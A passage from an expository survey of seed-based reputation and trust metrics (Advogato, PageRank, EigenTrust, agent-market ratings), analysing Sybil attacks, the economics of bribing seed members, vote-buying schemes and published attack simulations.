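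That last protection exists because each user is their own starting point. The keys near one user are far from most other users, so an attacker has to choose whom to fool. A shared seed set removes this protection because everyone's trust then passes through the same few members near the seeds, and an attacker who corrupts them can fool the whole network.

The rule also works only if every member has many certifiers. In a public database of keys for the encryption program PGP, about 35 per cent of the well-connected keys had only one certifier. Users could either reject a large part of the network or risk accepting forgeries that an attacker could make with a single stolen key.

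### Systems that fall to a single victim

Many other rules are weaker than Levien and Aiken's. Twigg and Dimmock, in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, examined several well-known ones, assuming that all members are equally easy to attack. The simplest rule accepts anyone whom a chain of endorsements reaches, and a variant in the X.509 standard for digital certificates also limits the chain's length. Under either rule, an attacker who steals just one suitable key can get any forgery accepted.

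More elaborate formulas often did no better. Jøsang's method, for example, treats opinions that arrive along different paths as independent when combining them, so an attacker with one stolen key can push the result towards any value. Another system judges members by how many complaints they make and receive, and a single corrupted member can file enough complaints to change the system's verdict. Twigg and Dimmock concluded that the added complexity did not seem to make these systems harder to attack.

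If one accepted member can admit unlimited fake accounts, a seed is no more valuable to an attacker than many other members. The attacker can ignore the seeds and look for the most careless member. Better rules limit how much trust an ordinary member can pass on, which makes seeds the more attractive target.

Twigg and Dimmock also asked how many more victims an attacker needs to make many forgeries. If one forgery requires ten victims, two may require twenty, or the same ten may be enough for both. They proved that the average number of victims per forgery lies between these extremes and never rises as the number of forgeries grows. Levien and Aiken's rule is optimal against a single forgery, but Twigg and Dimmock knew of no such result for many forgeries.

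This is a serious gap for a reputation system, because Sybil attackers usually want many accounts. In his later thesis, Levien traces the problem to judging each account separately. Once an attacker has corrupted enough members to get one false account accepted, the same members can support the next one. His solution was to judge all accounts at once, with a limited supply of trust.

### Advogato's limited supply

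Levien's rule for the Advogato site gives each member x a capacity c_x, which shrinks with distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, the seed had a capacity of 800, members one or two steps away had 200, and members three steps away had 50, with smaller values further out.

The rule can be pictured as a distribution of 800 admission tickets, all of which start at the seed. Each member keeps one ticket and can pass others to people they have certified, but no member x can receive more tickets than their capacity, c_x. A maximum flow algorithm finds the distribution that leaves as many members as possible with a ticket, and the site accepts those members. To run the algorithm, a computer replaces each member with two points. A link that can carry c_x − 1 tickets runs from the first point to the second, and another that can carry only the ticket the member keeps runs from the first point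 to a sink shared by all members. Each certification becomes a link with no limit from the issuer's second point to the recipient's first.

Levien and Aiken proved a limit on how many of the attacker's accounts can get in. Call honest members who certify the attacker's accounts "confused", and let C be the set of all of them. Then

accepted fake accounts ≤ Σ (c_x − 1), summed over the members x in C

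The proof uses the fact that every ticket that reaches a fake account must first pass through a confused member, who keeps one and can pass on at most c_x − 1. The fake accounts have to share the tickets that confused members pass on, no matter how many accounts the attacker creates or how they endorse one another.

A confused member three steps from the seed can therefore let in at most 49 fake accounts, and one who is one or two steps away can let in at most 199. The seed itself can let in up to 799, one for every ticket except the one it keeps. A single endorsement from the seed can let in up to 200 fake accounts, because the account it endorses has a capacity of 200. Such an endorsement is therefore slightly more useful to an attacker than complete control of a member one step away.

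A corrupt seed could also push honest members out. The algorithm Ruderman describes fills the shortest chains first, so if the seed certified 799 fake accounts directly, it would run out of tickets before any reached the honest members two or more steps away. Levien recognised that new endorsements can displace members the rule had already accepted, as they would here, and argued that a rule must allow this to resist attack.

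On the real site, trust started from four people. The wiki page *Advogato Trust Metric* lists their usernames as raph, miguel, federico and alan. Four members with a capacity of 200 each would account for all 800 tickets, so the "seed" in Ruderman's description was probably an artificial starting point above them. If so, one corrupt founder could have let in up to 199 fake accounts, about a quarter of the available places.

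### Ruderman's attack

Ruderman wrote the comparison for a graduate course on algorithms and used it to raise two objections to Advogato's rule. One is that the bound is reassuring only if members with large capacities are correspondingly hard to deceive. Capacities fall by about a factor of four at each step from the seed, but Ruderman saw little reason to think that someone four steps away is four times harder to trick than someone five steps away.

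The other objection is that the bound uses members' capacities after the attack, and an attacker can raise those capacities by moving members closer to the seed. This objection holds even if capacity measures cost perfectly.

In Ruderman's example, members at a certain distance have a capacity of 400, and those at the next five distances have capacities of 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. Suppose the cost of deceiving a member equals its capacity. The attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1, at a total cost of 800. The bound is then 399 fake accounts. The member with a capacity of 400 lets in all of them, because a member with a capacity of 1 keeps its only ticket.

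The attacker then has the expensive member certify one of the fake accounts, and that account certifies all 400 cheap members. They are now only two steps beyond the expensive member, which raises their capacities from 1 to 25. The bound becomes

400 × 24 + 1 × 399 = 9,999

This is 25 times the original figure for the same cost. The possible gain also grows with the square of the cost, so doubling the budget to 1,600 quadruples it. An attacker could then deceive 800 cheap members and one with a capacity of 800. If capacities again fall by a factor of four at each step, each cheap member's capacity rises to 50, and the bound becomes 800 × 49 + 799 = 39,999.

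Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* described a simpler version in which the expensive member certifies the cheap ones directly. A reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that Levien's proof may not have been meant to cover this. Attackers can make their own accounts look trustworthy because they control how those accounts behave, but they can't control how people see the cheap members, who are strangers to the expensive one. Brubeck argued that the proof holds if confused members make mistakes only about the attacker's accounts.

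Ruderman answered that the expensive member only needs to trust one of the attacker's accounts, which can then certify the cheap members. This makes the attack more expensive, but "not more than 4 times as expensive". Brubeck agreed. In the numerical example, direct certification would have raised the cheap members to 100 and the bound to 39,999. The indirect route reaches the same bound for 1,600, which is only twice the price of the direct route.

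The figure of 9,999 is still a ceiling, and Ruderman writes that "up to" this many fake accounts get in. Larger capacities help the attacker only if there are tickets to fill them, and the expensive member can pass on just 399. The rest must reach the cheap members through their honest certifiers. If each cheap member has ten certifiers with one spare ticket each, it can now collect ten tickets, keep one and pass on nine. The attacker then gets 3,600 accounts this way and 399 through the expensive member, for a total of 3,999. If the honest certifiers have no spare tickets, the attack gains very little. On Advogato itself, the seed's capacity of 800 would have stopped the growth long before 9,999.

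Ruderman did not test the attack on data from a real network, but the example shows that the bound doesn't limit what an attacker can gain for a given cost. Twenty-two years later, Prost still describes Advogato's rule as bounding the number of malicious identities. This is correct for the capacities after an attack, but nobody can know those in advance. Levien wrote in 2009 that Advogato's trust metrics had fulfilled their goals, but that good results depend on matching a metric's assumptions to the real implementation.

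### PageRank's linear bound

PageRank is not open to this attack, as Ruderman also proved. If no restarts go to the attacker's accounts, their total score after the attack is at most

(1/p − 1) × the total score of the confused members before the attack

where p is the chance that the walk stops at each step, the same quantity as the restart probability a. The factor is therefore the familiar (1 − a)/a, or 5.67 for a = 0.15. If the confused members held 1 per cent of the trust before the attack, the attacker can get at most 5.67 per cent.

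The proof depends on the first time a walk reaches a confused member. Up to that point the attacker has changed nothing on the walker's path, so the chance h of reaching a confused member is the same before and after the attack. A walk that ends on a fake account must have reached a confused member and then continued at least one more step, which has a probability of at most (1 − p)h. Before the attack, the confused members' total score was at least ph, because any walk that reached one had a chance p of stopping there. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the factor (1 − p)/p.

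Having an expensive member endorse cheap ones does not help the attacker here, since h already counts every walk that reaches any of them. To express this in money, Ruderman assumed that the cost of corrupting a web page is roughly proportional to its PageRank. Popular sites are more likely to protect themselves against hackers, and they charge more for links. If the assumption holds, the attacker's gain is at most proportional to the cost. This assumption is more plausible than Advogato's, at least for websites that earned their rank by attracting visitors.

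### When the seed itself is corrupt

Proofs about these systems usually assume that seeds may be deceived but are not hostile. MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, says in its article on trust metrics that the root set may be good or confused, "but not bad". A bribed seed counts as confused, because it is a real member whose endorsements lead to the attacker's accounts, while a seed that the attacker owned from the start counts as bad.

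PageRank's bound covers a bribed seed but offers little protection. One of ten equal seeds that nobody else endorses has 1.5 per cent of the trust, and multiplying by 5.67 gives a bound of 8.5 per cent. The attacker gets exactly that much by buying all the seed's endorsements, so the bound rules out nothing the attacker would want to do. The assumption about cost is also weaker for seeds, because their trust comes at least partly from being appointed, and a designer's decision to list a founder as a seed does not make that founder harder to bribe.

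If the attacker owns the seed, PageRank's bound no longer applies, because some restarts now go to the attacker. *Internet 3.0*, a proposal for ranking AI agents by their use and competence, has a bound that allows for this case. *Internet 3.0* (2025) limits a colluding group's share in its usage ranking to

α + (1 − α)v_S

where α is the chance of continuing the walk, unlike MeritRank's α, and v_S is the share of restarts that go to the group. With α = 0.85 and a tenth of the restarts, the limit is 86.5 per cent. It is so high because it allows for honest members who endorse nobody outside the group. If they endorse nobody inside it, a group that includes one of ten seeds and endorses only its own accounts has exactly 10 per cent.

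Advogato's bound fails more completely, because a corrupt seed can fill every place but its own. The only remaining limit is the fixed number of places. A designer could reduce the damage by giving the seed fewer tickets, but that would also leave fewer places for honest members.

Starting from each user's own experience avoids a common seed, but the same weakness remains on a smaller scale. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents ratings for a market where software agents buy services from one another. One of its rules measures the flow of past payments from a buyer, through providers the buyer already uses and those providers' other customers, to a new provider. The paper proves that no provider can score more than the buyer has spent with its known providers. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of these known providers, which act as seeds.

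Suppose a buyer has paid $30 to one known provider. To get a score of 30 through that provider, an attacker creates a fake customer that pays $30 to the known provider and $30 to the attacker's new service. The attacker keeps the second payment but loses the first if the known provider is honest. If the attacker has captured the known provider, the attacker gets the first payment back too, and the attack costs two transaction fees.

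## When bribing a seed pays

An attacker who buys one seed in ten can gain at least 8.5 per cent of a network's trust, but must first offer a bribe the seed will accept. A short calculation gives the lowest such bribe for a seed interested only in money.

### The price of one seed

Suppose a seed expects to earn V from staying honest, counting future fees, grants and anything else its good name will bring. It may also have deposited a stake S, which it forfeits if it is caught selling endorsements. A seed that sells endorsements is caught with probability q.

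An honest seed keeps V + S. A seed that takes a bribe b keeps the bribe in any case, and keeps V + S as well unless someone catches it. On average it ends up with

b + (1 − q)(V + S)

This is more than V + S if

b > q(V + S)

An attacker who needs k seeds therefore pays about kq(V + S), and the attack is profitable if the attacker's gain G is larger than that:

G > kq(V + S)

Suppose an attacker needs to bribe three seeds. Each seed's future is worth $5,000 if it stays honest, and a bribed seed has a 20 per cent chance of being detected. Without stakes, each seed needs a bribe of just over 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000, so the attack costs about $3,000. If each seed has staked $10,000, the bribe rises to 0.2 × $15,000 = $3,000 per seed, or $9,000 in total. The table shows how the total changes with the chance of detection.

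| Chance of detection, q | Three seeds, no stakes | Three seeds, $10,000 staked by each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.05 | $750 | $2,250 |
| 0.2 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.6 | $9,000 | $27,000 |

Tripling the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.6 deters bribery as much as the stakes do, and stakes are useless if nobody checks. Detection also has to lead to punishment. A seed that endorsed a fake account can often claim believably that the account fooled it, so a network that forgives honest mistakes will have a low q for the first few sales.

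V is a deterrent for people in positions comparable to a seed's. *SoK* (2024) surveys attacks on DAOs, online organisations whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain. Some members let delegates vote for them. According to the survey, a delegate who takes bribes stands to lose their reputation and the earnings that depend on it, and may face criminal charges. It nevertheless suggests that delegates could be particularly attractive targets for bribery.

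V also shrinks as a seed's remaining time in the network gets shorter, so a departing seed has the strongest reason to sell. By the formula, a founder who plans to leave next month, with only $100 still to earn and no stake, should sell for just over $20. The account is still worth as much to the attacker because it still receives its full share of restarts. Prost lists "reputation trading", the purchase of an established identity or its endorsements, among the threats to a reputation system, and notes that reputation becomes a tradeable asset as soon as names can be transferred.

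### Are founders safe?

EigenTrust's designers trusted founders because founders have little reason to destroy what they built. In the price model, this assumes that founders have a large V. That may be true when a network opens, but the attacker's gain can grow much faster than V.

Suppose a network with ten seeds divides a grant budget in proportion to trust scores. With a restart probability of 0.15, bribing three seeds gives the attacker at least 25.5 per cent of the trust. If the budget is $10,000, the attacker gets $2,550 from one round of grants, which doesn't cover the $3,000 that three unstaked seeds would cost. Bribery becomes profitable at a budget of about $11,800. The $10,000 stakes raise that threshold to about $35,300. With a budget of $1 million, the attacker gets $255,000, far more than the same three seeds cost with or without stakes.

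To keep bribery unprofitable at that size without stakes, each seed would need to expect future income worth $425,000 from staying honest. A network that paid this out of its grants over ten rounds would have to give each seed 4.25 per cent of every round's budget, so ten seeds would take 42.5 per cent. Even this would deter only an attacker who expects to collect from a single round.

Some founders own part of the network and so share in its growth, but their stake adds to V only what they would lose from it after being caught. A founder who holds $1 million of the network's tokens, and expects a scandal to cut the token price by 5 per cent, has another $50,000 at risk. At q = 0.2, this raises the smallest bribe that founder would accept by $10,000. The argument for using founders as seeds is therefore reasonable for a new network with little to steal, or for founders whose wealth depends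 on the network's good name. It doesn't justify keeping the same unpaid founders as seeds once the network starts distributing large sums.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a seed that has no conscience and doesn't mind risk. Real seeds usually have a conscience and dislike risk, so bribing them costs more than the formula predicts. If selling an endorsement feels as bad as losing c dollars, the price rises to q(V + S) + c, and some people won't sell at any price.

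Risk aversion has a smaller but calculable effect. Suppose V and S make up $15,000 of a seed's total wealth of $20,000, and the seed values every doubling of its wealth equally. If it had a one in five chance of losing the $15,000, it would want a bribe of about $4,250, while a seed indifferent to risk would accept $3,000.

Friendship can raise or lower a seed's price. A seed may refuse to cheat people it knows, or may endorse an old friend's dubious accounts for nothing. Threats can only lower the price. If an attacker credibly threatens harm that the seed would pay H to avoid, the price falls to q(V + S) − H, which may be negative.

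The formula also gives the lowest price a seed would accept, but the attacker may have to pay more. If the attacker needs three seeds and there are ten to choose from, it can turn to another whenever one asks for too much. If only one seed is suitable and knows it, that seed can ask for almost all of G. Approaching seeds is also risky, because any of them might report the offer.

### Grandi and Turrini's restaurant

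The attacker's gain depends on whom the bribed member influences. *A network-based rating system and its resistance to bribery* (Grandi and Turrini, 2016) analyses this for a restaurant owner who pays customers to raise their ratings of the restaurant.

In the model, customers are linked by friendship, and each may rate the restaurant from 0 to 1. Customer c sees only the average of the ratings in the circle N(c), which consists of c and c's friends. This is a simple form of personal trust. Customers are more likely to visit if they see a higher average, so the restaurant's income is the sum of the averages that all its customers see. The owner can pay c a bribe of σ(c), which raises c's rating by the same amount, up to the maximum of 1.

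The value of bribing c depends on c's influence weight. If everybody rates, it is

w_c = Σ 1/|N(k)|, summed over every k in N(c)

Here |N(k)| is the number of people in k's circle. If k sees five ratings, each counts for a fifth of the average, so raising c's rating by 1 raises k's average by 1/5. Adding this up over everyone who sees c's rating gives w_c. A bribe of σ(c) therefore brings in w_cσ(c) and costs σ(c). The owner's total profit from a set of bribes that pushes nobody above the maximum is

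r(σ) = Σ (w_c − 1)σ(c), summed over all customers c

A bribe is profitable if w_c is greater than 1. Suppose five customers form a star, with one in the centre and four around it who know only the centre. All five rate the restaurant 0.5, and the owner considers spending 0.5 to raise one rating to 1.

| Bribed customer | Influence weight | Profit from a bribe of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The centre | 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.2 | (2.2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.6 |
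| One of the outer four | 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7 | (0.7 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.15 |

Each outer customer sees an average made up half of their own rating and half of the centre's. Their own rating also makes up a fifth of the average the centre sees, but the other three outer customers never see it.

If the owner knows that the network is a star but not who is in the centre, a random bribe has a one-in-five chance of reaching the centre and earning 0.6, and a four-in-five chance of losing 0.15, so the expected profit is zero. Grandi and Turrini proved that this holds for every network in which all customers rate and the owner considers every arrangement of them equally likely. Each customer's average divides one unit of influence among that customer's circle, so n customers have n units of influence in total, an average of 1 each. A bribe to a randomly chosen customer is therefore expected to bring in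 exactly what it costs.

The average profit from bribing a random customer is zero because Grandi and Turrini set both the income from one point of rating and the cost of buying it to 1. They write that such simplifications hardly matter to their results, but this one does. If a full point of rating brings in $30 and costs the owner $10 in free food, a $10 bribe to a random customer brings in $30 on average. Hiding people's positions stops an attacker from picking the best target, but it can't make bribery unprofitable when a point of rating costs less than it brings in.

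### When some members stay silent

The result also fails if some customers don't rate. They still read ratings, so the total influence is still n, but only the r customers who rate share it. Their average weight is n/r, which is more than 1.

Grandi and Turrini give an example with three customers in a line. Two of them rate the restaurant 0.2 and the third gives no rating. The owner pays one of the raters 0.2 without knowing who stands where. The profit is 0.2 if that rater is in the middle, 0.1 if the customer who gave no rating is, and zero if the other rater is. The average is 0.1, which matches the expected profit for a weight of 3/2.

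Bribing a customer who has given no rating can also be profitable. In a star network where the central customer has given no rating and the four outer customers each rate the restaurant 0.2, the restaurant makes a profit of 0.76 by paying the central customer 1 for a perfect rating. This matters for reputation networks because many members never endorse anyone, so the few who do have disproportionate influence.

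Personal ratings limit what one bribe can achieve. Grandi and Turrini proved that bribing a single customer under their system always earns less than the number of people in that customer's circle. An ordinary rating site, which shows everyone the same average, has no such limit. With 1,000 customers and only ten ratings, a bribe of 0.5 raises the average by 0.05, which brings in 50, for a profit of 49.5. The profit grows as more customers join without rating. If everyone rated, however, no bribe would be profitable on such a site.

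A shared seed gives the attacker the advantages of both cases. Its position is often public, so the attacker doesn't have to guess where the centre is, and its endorsements affect everyone's scores. The restaurant model doesn't show how large the effect would be in a system like EigenTrust, because its friendships are mutual and its ratings influence only direct neighbours. It also sets the bribe at the price of a meal, leaving out anything a customer might lose by lying. An attacker deciding whether to bribe a seed would have to compare the gain from the seed's position with q(V + S).

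### Finding the best people to bribe

When every customer rates, choosing whom to bribe is easy. The owner calculates each customer's weight and pays customers in order from highest weight to lowest, until the money runs out or no remaining weight is above 1. Grandi, Stewart and Turrini (2018) showed in *The Complexity of Bribery in Network-Based Rating Systems* that this method no longer guarantees the best result when some customers do not rate.

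In one example, six silent customers all know one another, and each also knows a different outside customer, who rates the restaurant 0.5. The most profitable single bribe is to pay a silent customer 1 for a perfect rating. This makes a profit of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for raising an outside customer's rating to 1. But an owner who starts with that bribe and keeps choosing the most profitable next one makes at most 2.5 in total, while paying the six outside customers 0.5 each would make 3.

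Grandi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any set of bribes reaches a given profit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They conclude that such a system can be manipulated in theory but that doing so is intractable in practice. *Personalised rating* combines this result with the earlier model.

The practical conclusion is too strong, because the proof concerns the best possible bribes in the hardest networks, and an attacker only needs a profitable bribe. Even the mistaken owner in the example makes at least 0.75. The difficulty also comes from having many people to choose among. Ten seeds form only 1,023 possible groups, all of which a computer can check in a moment.

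### A promise that costs nothing

These calculations all assume that both sides keep their word. A seed that endorses first may never be paid, an attacker who pays first may never get the endorsement, and neither can take the dispute to court. But if the attacker can make a believable promise, the bribe may cost far less than the price model suggests.

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2015) describes a bribery attack that he credits to Andrew Miller. It targets systems that ask many people to vote on a fact and pay each voter a reward P for agreeing with the majority. Voters expect each other to tell the truth, so telling the truth is the best way to earn the reward.

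Suppose the true answer is 0 and an attacker wants the group to answer 1. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small amount ε to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0. The table shows what one voter earns.

| Majority of the others | You vote 0 | You vote 1, without the promise | You vote 1, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote 0 | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Vote 1 | 0 | P | P |

With the promise in place, voting 1 earns more whatever the others do. If everyone follows their own interest, the majority votes 1 and the attacker pays nothing. With eleven voters, a reward of $100 and an ε of $1, the attacker would owe at most $505 if the majority voted 0, because no more than five people could then have voted 1.

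The voters have to believe that the attacker would pay. Buterin suggests convincing them with a contract on a blockchain, the attacker's own reputation, or a trusted third party who holds the money. If voters in the minority lose a deposit, the attacker has to promise more than the deposit, though a successful attack still costs nothing. Buterin also notes that Bitcoin mining has survived despite a similar weakness, perhaps because enough people behave altruistically to make attackers doubt that they would succeed.

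### Committees and decisive votes

Economists had already found the same trick in committee votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, first drafted in 2000) describes three neighbours who jointly own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build on. Each neighbour would lose θ if the sale went ahead, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus θ if that vote is decisive.

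Voting yes is then always the better choice, because a neighbour whose vote is decisive receives full compensation and one whose vote isn't decisive gains a penny. All three vote yes, so no single vote decides the result, and the developer gets the land for three pennies. Dal Bó proved that this works for committees of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity.

Conscience has a large effect here. If voting yes also costs each neighbour α, whatever the result, the developer has to pay at least the smaller of

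2(θ + α) and 3α

With θ = $5,000 and α = $100, the developer pays $300 in total. This compensates three people for their guilt but not for the $15,000 of damage. The scheme also requires the developer to see how each person voted. A developer who can reward only a neighbour's own vote, or only the final result, has to spend about 2θ, or $10,000.

Uncertainty about the other members can bring the price of simple bribes back down. In *Buying voters* (2024), committee members receive a bribe just for voting yes, and each accepts if the bribe exceeds their loss from the proposal multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. In a three-member committee with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies that everyone accepts a bribe of just over 0.3 if all follow the same rule. The three bribes cost about 0.9, against an average combined loss of 1.5. Members accept less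 than they stand to lose because they expect the proposal to pass without them.

Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, makes a similar argument about blockchain miners, the people whose computers confirm transactions. If most mining power belongs to small miners, each one hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage. An attacker can then bribe a majority for less than its members expect to lose from the attack.

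These results apply directly to seeds that vote on whom to admit. EigenTrust counts each seed's endorsements separately, so no vote is decisive, and k times the price of one seed is a fair estimate of the price of bribing k seeds. Even there, the seeds may rely on one another to punish bribery. If ten seeds vote on whether to expel a member who sold endorsements, an attacker who bribes six of them brings q close to zero for all six. The attacker could promise to cover any seed's losses from expulsion and, if enough seeds believed it, would never have to pay. A larger seed set is therefore not always more expensive to corrupt.

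### When the stake loses its value

Seeds may also give less weight to V and S if they expect the attack to ruin the network anyway. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) studied this problem in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, looking at blockchains where people's power is proportional to the tokens they hold. They distinguish bribes paid for misbehaving, whether or not the attack works, from bribes paid only if it works.

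An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If the attacker pays for misbehaviour, universal honesty isn't an equilibrium, because a single participant can take the money without causing any harm. If the attacker pays only for success, universal honesty is an equilibrium, because one corrupt participant can't make the attack succeed and so earns nothing. Universal corruption is an equilibrium in both cases.

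Confiscating the deposits of people who misbehave can make honesty an equilibrium even when an attacker pays for misbehaviour. But Karakostas and colleagues found that another equilibrium remains, in which everybody accepts a bribe, and that the attacker can sustain it more cheaply the more the attack lowers the token's price. Losing a deposit deters people less if they expect its tokens to become nearly worthless.

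In the earlier example with stakes, bribing three seeds cost $9,000. Suppose now that V and S are in the network's own tokens, that everyone expects the attack to cut the token price by 90 per cent, and that the attacker bribes four seeds although three are enough. No single refusal can then stop the attack, so each seed has only $1,500 left to protect. It will accept just over $300, so bribing all four costs about $1,200.

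Most people who buy endorsements want the network to survive, but a saboteur wants it to fail. Karakostas and colleagues point out that supporters of a rival system may attack a young one to discredit it and take its market. Seeds also hold their largest share of the trust when a network is young.

### Bribes enforced by software

Karakostas and colleagues credit Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed account of bribery attacks on blockchains. Bribery in this setting is a way of renting influence. An attacker who rents most of a currency's mining power for an hour avoids the loss that an owner would suffer if the currency collapsed. Similarly, an attacker who hires a seed risks that seed's reputation instead of one the attacker built through honest work.

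Renting an endorsement used to require trust between buyer and seller. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons why vote buying usually fails in ordinary elections: it is generally a crime, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller can't be sure of getting paid. Many reputation networks lack the protection of secrecy, because anyone can look up who endorsed whom.

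Smart contracts can remove the need for buyer and seller to trust each other. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when a condition is met, such as a particular vote appearing on the public record. The buyer can't withhold the payment, and the seller can't collect it without delivering. Hacking Distributed published a working example for a poll of Ethereum's users. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) presents contracts by McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn that rent computing power from miners who have no reason to trust the attacker. One of them pays miners in one currency for damaging another, so the bribe keeps its value even if the damaged currency collapses.

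An ordinary contract is public, so everyone can see that somebody is buying votes, and often how many. Hacking Distributed described how secure hardware could hide the trade. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't interfere with, and that can prove to a stranger which program it is running. A member could use one to rent out a credential, letting the buyer sign one agreed statement with the member's key but not take the member's money.

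Hacking Distributed called a hidden organisation that buys votes in this way a "Dark DAO". The number of people who had joined might be hidden from everyone, even its creator. Hacking Distributed argued that checking members' identities is no defence, since people can rent out their verified identities, and named the identity-based network Circles among the systems at risk. The same tools could also be used to coerce people, by forcing them to use software that restricts how they vote.

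Levien distinguished between buying a single endorsement and buying control of a whole account. For a seed, renting out its credential falls between the two. The seed keeps its account and its honest income, and the buyer gets the agreed number of endorsements. If the arrangement stays hidden, q falls, and so does the price.

Dark DAOs were still theoretical in 2018. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built the first working prototypes, which pay participants if and only if they vote as instructed. They define a Dark DAO broadly, as a DAO designed to subvert the credentials of any identity system. A few large token holders controlled most DAOs, so they did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, but they expected the threat to become realistic as power spread and bribers had to reach many people.

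Seed sets are small, so an attacker who needs only three people can talk to them directly instead of building a secret market for thousands. Automatic enforcement would mainly help if the attacker and the seed still don't trust each other after talking, particularly if they know each other only by pseudonyms.

Later work on contract-enforced bribery studies Ethereum's validators, who stake money for the right to confirm transactions. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents contracts that pay validators to vote for an attacker's version of the record, to leave the system, or to influence its random numbers. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts*, a forum post about the work, puts the cost of the vote-buying attack at under 0.09 ether, Ethereum's currency. These contracts make the participants and the size of each bribe public, though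 the 2025 paper suggests that existing cryptographic methods could conceal both.

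## Simulations of attacks on seed-based reputation

Whether a seed is worth bribing depends partly on the damage it could do, which simulations can estimate. Researchers build an artificial network, decide which members will cheat and how, and measure the effects. The experiments that made EigenTrust well known kept every seed honest, so they show how well seeds protect a network from outsiders. Only a few later studies gave starting trust to untrustworthy members.

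### EigenTrust's four attacks

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and enough malicious peers to make up as much as 70 per cent of the network. When a peer requested a file, others up to seven steps away could answer, and the requester chose among them with a probability that depended on their trust scores. If the file was bad, the requester tried another peer until it got a good copy. Each experiment ran for 30 cycles of 50 rounds, with new scores after every cycle. The researchers averaged the results of five runs.

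The settings favoured the attackers. Malicious peers joined by connecting to the ten best-connected peers, so that many requests would reach them. They answered the most popular 20 per cent of requests, while the seeds answered only the most popular 5 per cent. The attackers followed four strategies, which the paper calls threat models.

| Threat model | What malicious peers do | Malicious share of network | Bad downloads with EigenTrust |
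|---|---|---|---|
| A: individuals | Always send bad files and give high ratings to others who do | 0–70% | About 10% |
| B: collective | Always send bad files, and endorse one another in a ring | 0–70% | About 10% |
| C: camouflage | Form a ring as in B, but send some good files | 27% | 28% at worst |
| D: spies | Some send only good files and endorse partners who send only bad ones | 39% | About 5,000 downloads, in return for 500 good uploads |

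When 40 per cent of peers were malicious and formed a ring, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. The 87 per cent is high partly because a requester who received a bad file kept trying and could receive several more. The 10 per cent includes honest mistakes. The simulation made good peers send a faulty file one time in twenty, so 5 per cent of downloads were bad even with no malicious peers.

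The ring in model B gained almost nothing because good peers had no reason to endorse its members. Kamvar and colleagues report that it would have raised its scores considerably in a network without seeds. Their results for large malicious groups, including those with 70 per cent of peers, assume that the network calculates scores correctly. In the decentralised version, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with more than 40 per cent of the network could falsify the results.

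Attackers did better in models C and D, where they earned endorsements from good peers. Mixing good files with bad ones worked best when half of the attackers' files were good, but providing good files worked against their aim if they wanted to ruin the network. In one run, they had to provide 1,850 good files to spread 5,000 bad ones.

Spies never sent a bad file, so other peers had no reason to stop trusting them, and the spies passed that trust to partners who sent only bad files. With 500 good uploads, this strategy (model D) produced about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads in model C. Kamvar and colleagues reported the model D results as download counts, not percentages.

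The paper also describes a configuration in which attackers provided only about 100 good files and still caused almost as many bad downloads as in the others. It identifies this as the group of 40 malicious peers with no spies, but that group would have sent no good files, so the intended group was probably the one with one spy. If so, the attackers needed only one well-regarded spy to cause most of the damage.

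A bribed seed would act as a spy without first having to earn trust. None of the four models includes one, because the three seeds are always good peers. The experiments therefore assumed that the warning against having pre-trusted peers in a malicious collective had been followed, and they could not show what happens when it isn't.

The formula for a corrupted seed gives a rough idea of the missing result. If one of three equal seeds endorsed only the ring in model B, and the restart probability were 0.15, the ring would receive at least 0.85/3, or 28 per cent, of all trust. The victims' complaints would not cancel this endorsement, because EigenTrust counts a negative rating as zero. The share of bad downloads could be higher or lower than 28 per cent, because requesters choose only among the peers that answer them.

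Kamvar and colleagues discussed two further attacks without simulating them. In one, an attacker uses thousands of disposable identities to exploit the 10 per cent chance that a requester tries a peer with no trust. These identities would also crowd out honest newcomers, so they proposed making new accounts harder to create. In the other, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads and behaves well otherwise. They acknowledged that EigenTrust does not deal with this attack.

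### Good files and dishonest ratings

EigenTrust also assumes that peers who share good files rate others honestly. Nine years after the original experiments, Fan, Liu and colleagues tested this assumption in *EigenTrust++*. They repeated models A and B with three seeds, but made good peers give dishonest ratings between 0 and 40 per cent of the time.

Bad downloads rose quickly as dishonest ratings became more common. When good peers rated dishonestly 40 per cent of the time and malicious peers made up 10 to 30 per cent of the network, EigenTrust did worse than choosing peers at random. When malicious peers made up more than 30 per cent, it did only slightly better than random choice.

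This shows how much EigenTrust depends on honest endorsements, but it does not isolate the effect of a dishonest seed. Fan and colleagues do not state whether the seeds were among the dishonest raters. The good peers also had no common purpose, whereas a briber would direct a seed's endorsements to particular accounts.

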